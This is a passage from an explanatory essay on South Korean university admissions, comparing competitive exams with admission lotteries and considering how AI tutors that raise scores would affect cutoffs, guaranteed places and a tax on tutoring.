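Suppose that students notice only half the value of what they learn, as many teenagers probably do. With the contest they do 10 units and gain 50. With the lottery they do 5 and gain 37.5. The contest now does better, because fear of missing a place makes up for students' short-sightedness. A qualifying exam or ordinary school tests that students have to pass would keep some of this pressure. But a country whose teenagers study 50 hours a week seems much more likely to have too much pressure than too little.

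Whether a lottery is fair is harder to settle. If half of all children qualified for Kim's lottery, the most able student in the country would have a 37% chance of a place she is now almost certain to get. An unlucky applicant could reasonably feel cheated. But luck already decides many cases near a cutoff, where an applicant can lose a place through one careless mistake rather than a lack of merit. A weighted lottery, which gives better candidates a higher chance, is a reasonable compromise. Times Higher Education reported in 2023 that Dutch university and student organisations preferred one. Weighting can bring back some inequality because richer students tend to have better grades, as Erasmus Magazine's *Do medicine programmes actually want to introduce the lottery system again?* notes.

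### If AI makes high scores common

Top scores are already very close together in South Korea. Jongro Academy estimated in November 2026 that six leading medical schools would require 298 marks out of 300 (채, 2026, *올해 수능 시험에서 2개만 틀려도 이 대학엔 못 간다*). If AI tutors bring many more students to that level, the exam will be little help in identifying which of them would make the best doctor. Examiners could set harder questions, but families would then prepare for those. Drawing lots among the top scorers would barely lower the quality of the students admitted. But it would also do little to reduce tutoring, because students would still need a near-perfect score to enter the draw.

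A broad lottery would do more, especially if universities fixed the qualifying mark in advance. If 70% of candidates reach the mark today and AI tutors raise everyone's score by 0.3 SD, about 80% will reach it, and the race should weaken further. If universities instead always admit the top 70% to the draw, the required mark rises with everyone's scores, and the higher scores don't get a larger share of candidates into the draw. A fixed mark has this effect only if examiners don't make the exam harder as scores improve.

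Extra places would work much as they do now, because a gain that all candidates share leaves their chances unchanged, however many places there are. The value of the extra places depends on whether AI leaves enough good jobs for the additional graduates. Guaranteeing places to the top pupils in each school would still protect pupils at schools that use AI badly. But class rank usually depends on coursework as well as exams, so schools would have to base it on supervised work to stop pupils from winning a guaranteed place with essays written by an AI assistant.

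A tax on tutoring would be much less effective with AI tutors. A 20% tax would add $4 to a $20 monthly subscription and nothing to the price of a free AI tutor. It would still make human tutors more expensive, so some families would switch to AI and save money, but their children could study just as long. The richest families would probably keep their human tutors and pay the tax.
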